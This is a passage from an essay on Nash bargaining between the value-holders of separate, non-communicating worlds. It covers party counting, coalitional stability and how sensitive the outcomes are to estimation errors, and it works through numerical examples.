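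With many worlds, how the parties are counted can matter more than the choice of rule. The earlier case had ten copies of World 1 from the swap example, where A's holders live, and one World 2. The default is (10, 1). If all of A's holders count as one party, the Nash solution is about (11.3, 5). If each of the ten populations counts separately, it is about (12.4, 1.7), and B's gain falls from 4 to 0.7. The market described earlier gave all the gains to B, for totals of (10, 9).

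Nash's rule also rewards parties that contribute nothing. Add a third world to the swap example, home to the holders of a value C. It can produce 1 for C but nothing for A or B, while each of the other worlds could produce 3 for C. The product of the gains is zero unless C gains something, so under the rule people in the first two worlds spend two-ninths of their resources on C. All three values then receive 2.33, but A's and B's holders could get 3 each by leaving C's holders out.

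Treutlein calls an outcome coalitionally stable if no group can leave and make all its members better off, and he shows that the Nash solution is sometimes unstable. With additive values, a stable outcome always exists if people who consider leaving expect the worst Pareto-optimal response from everyone else, but may not exist if they expect the others to return to their default. In our example, (3, 3, 1) is stable, which suggests restricting the bargain to parties with something to offer.

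### What people need to know

Unlike fixed weights, Nash's rule requires people to estimate every value's total and default as well as their own world's productivities. *Stochastic Online Fisher Markets* (2022) states a similar assumption for markets, that a central planner can calculate equilibrium prices from the Eisenberg–Gale program if she knows every buyer's budget and utilities. Worlds that cannot communicate have no such planner. Their people cannot watch the totals and correct the weights as they go, so they must adjust the weights to the gains entirely by calculation.

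Nash's rule guarantees a gain only according to the estimates people put into it. In the two-world example, the people of World 1 should spend 30 per cent on A because World 2 can produce 4 units of B. If they thought it could produce 5, they would spend 36 per cent, and B's gain would fall from 1.6 to 1.1. If they thought it could produce 8, they would spend 55 per cent and end up with 7.6 units of B, less than their default.

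Large numbers of worlds make the task somewhat easier, because people can estimate averages instead of individual worlds. Suppose everyone in the bell-curve example believes that A's holders live in 70 per cent of the worlds, when the true figure is 80 per cent. They calculate a weight ratio of 1.6 instead of 2.1. Both sides still gain, but A rises by only 4 per cent instead of 12, while B rises by 156 per cent instead of 100.

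If the worlds are nearly identical, people should use their estimates to calculate a share of resources for each value, not a weight ratio, so that a small error shifts only a small part of the resources.
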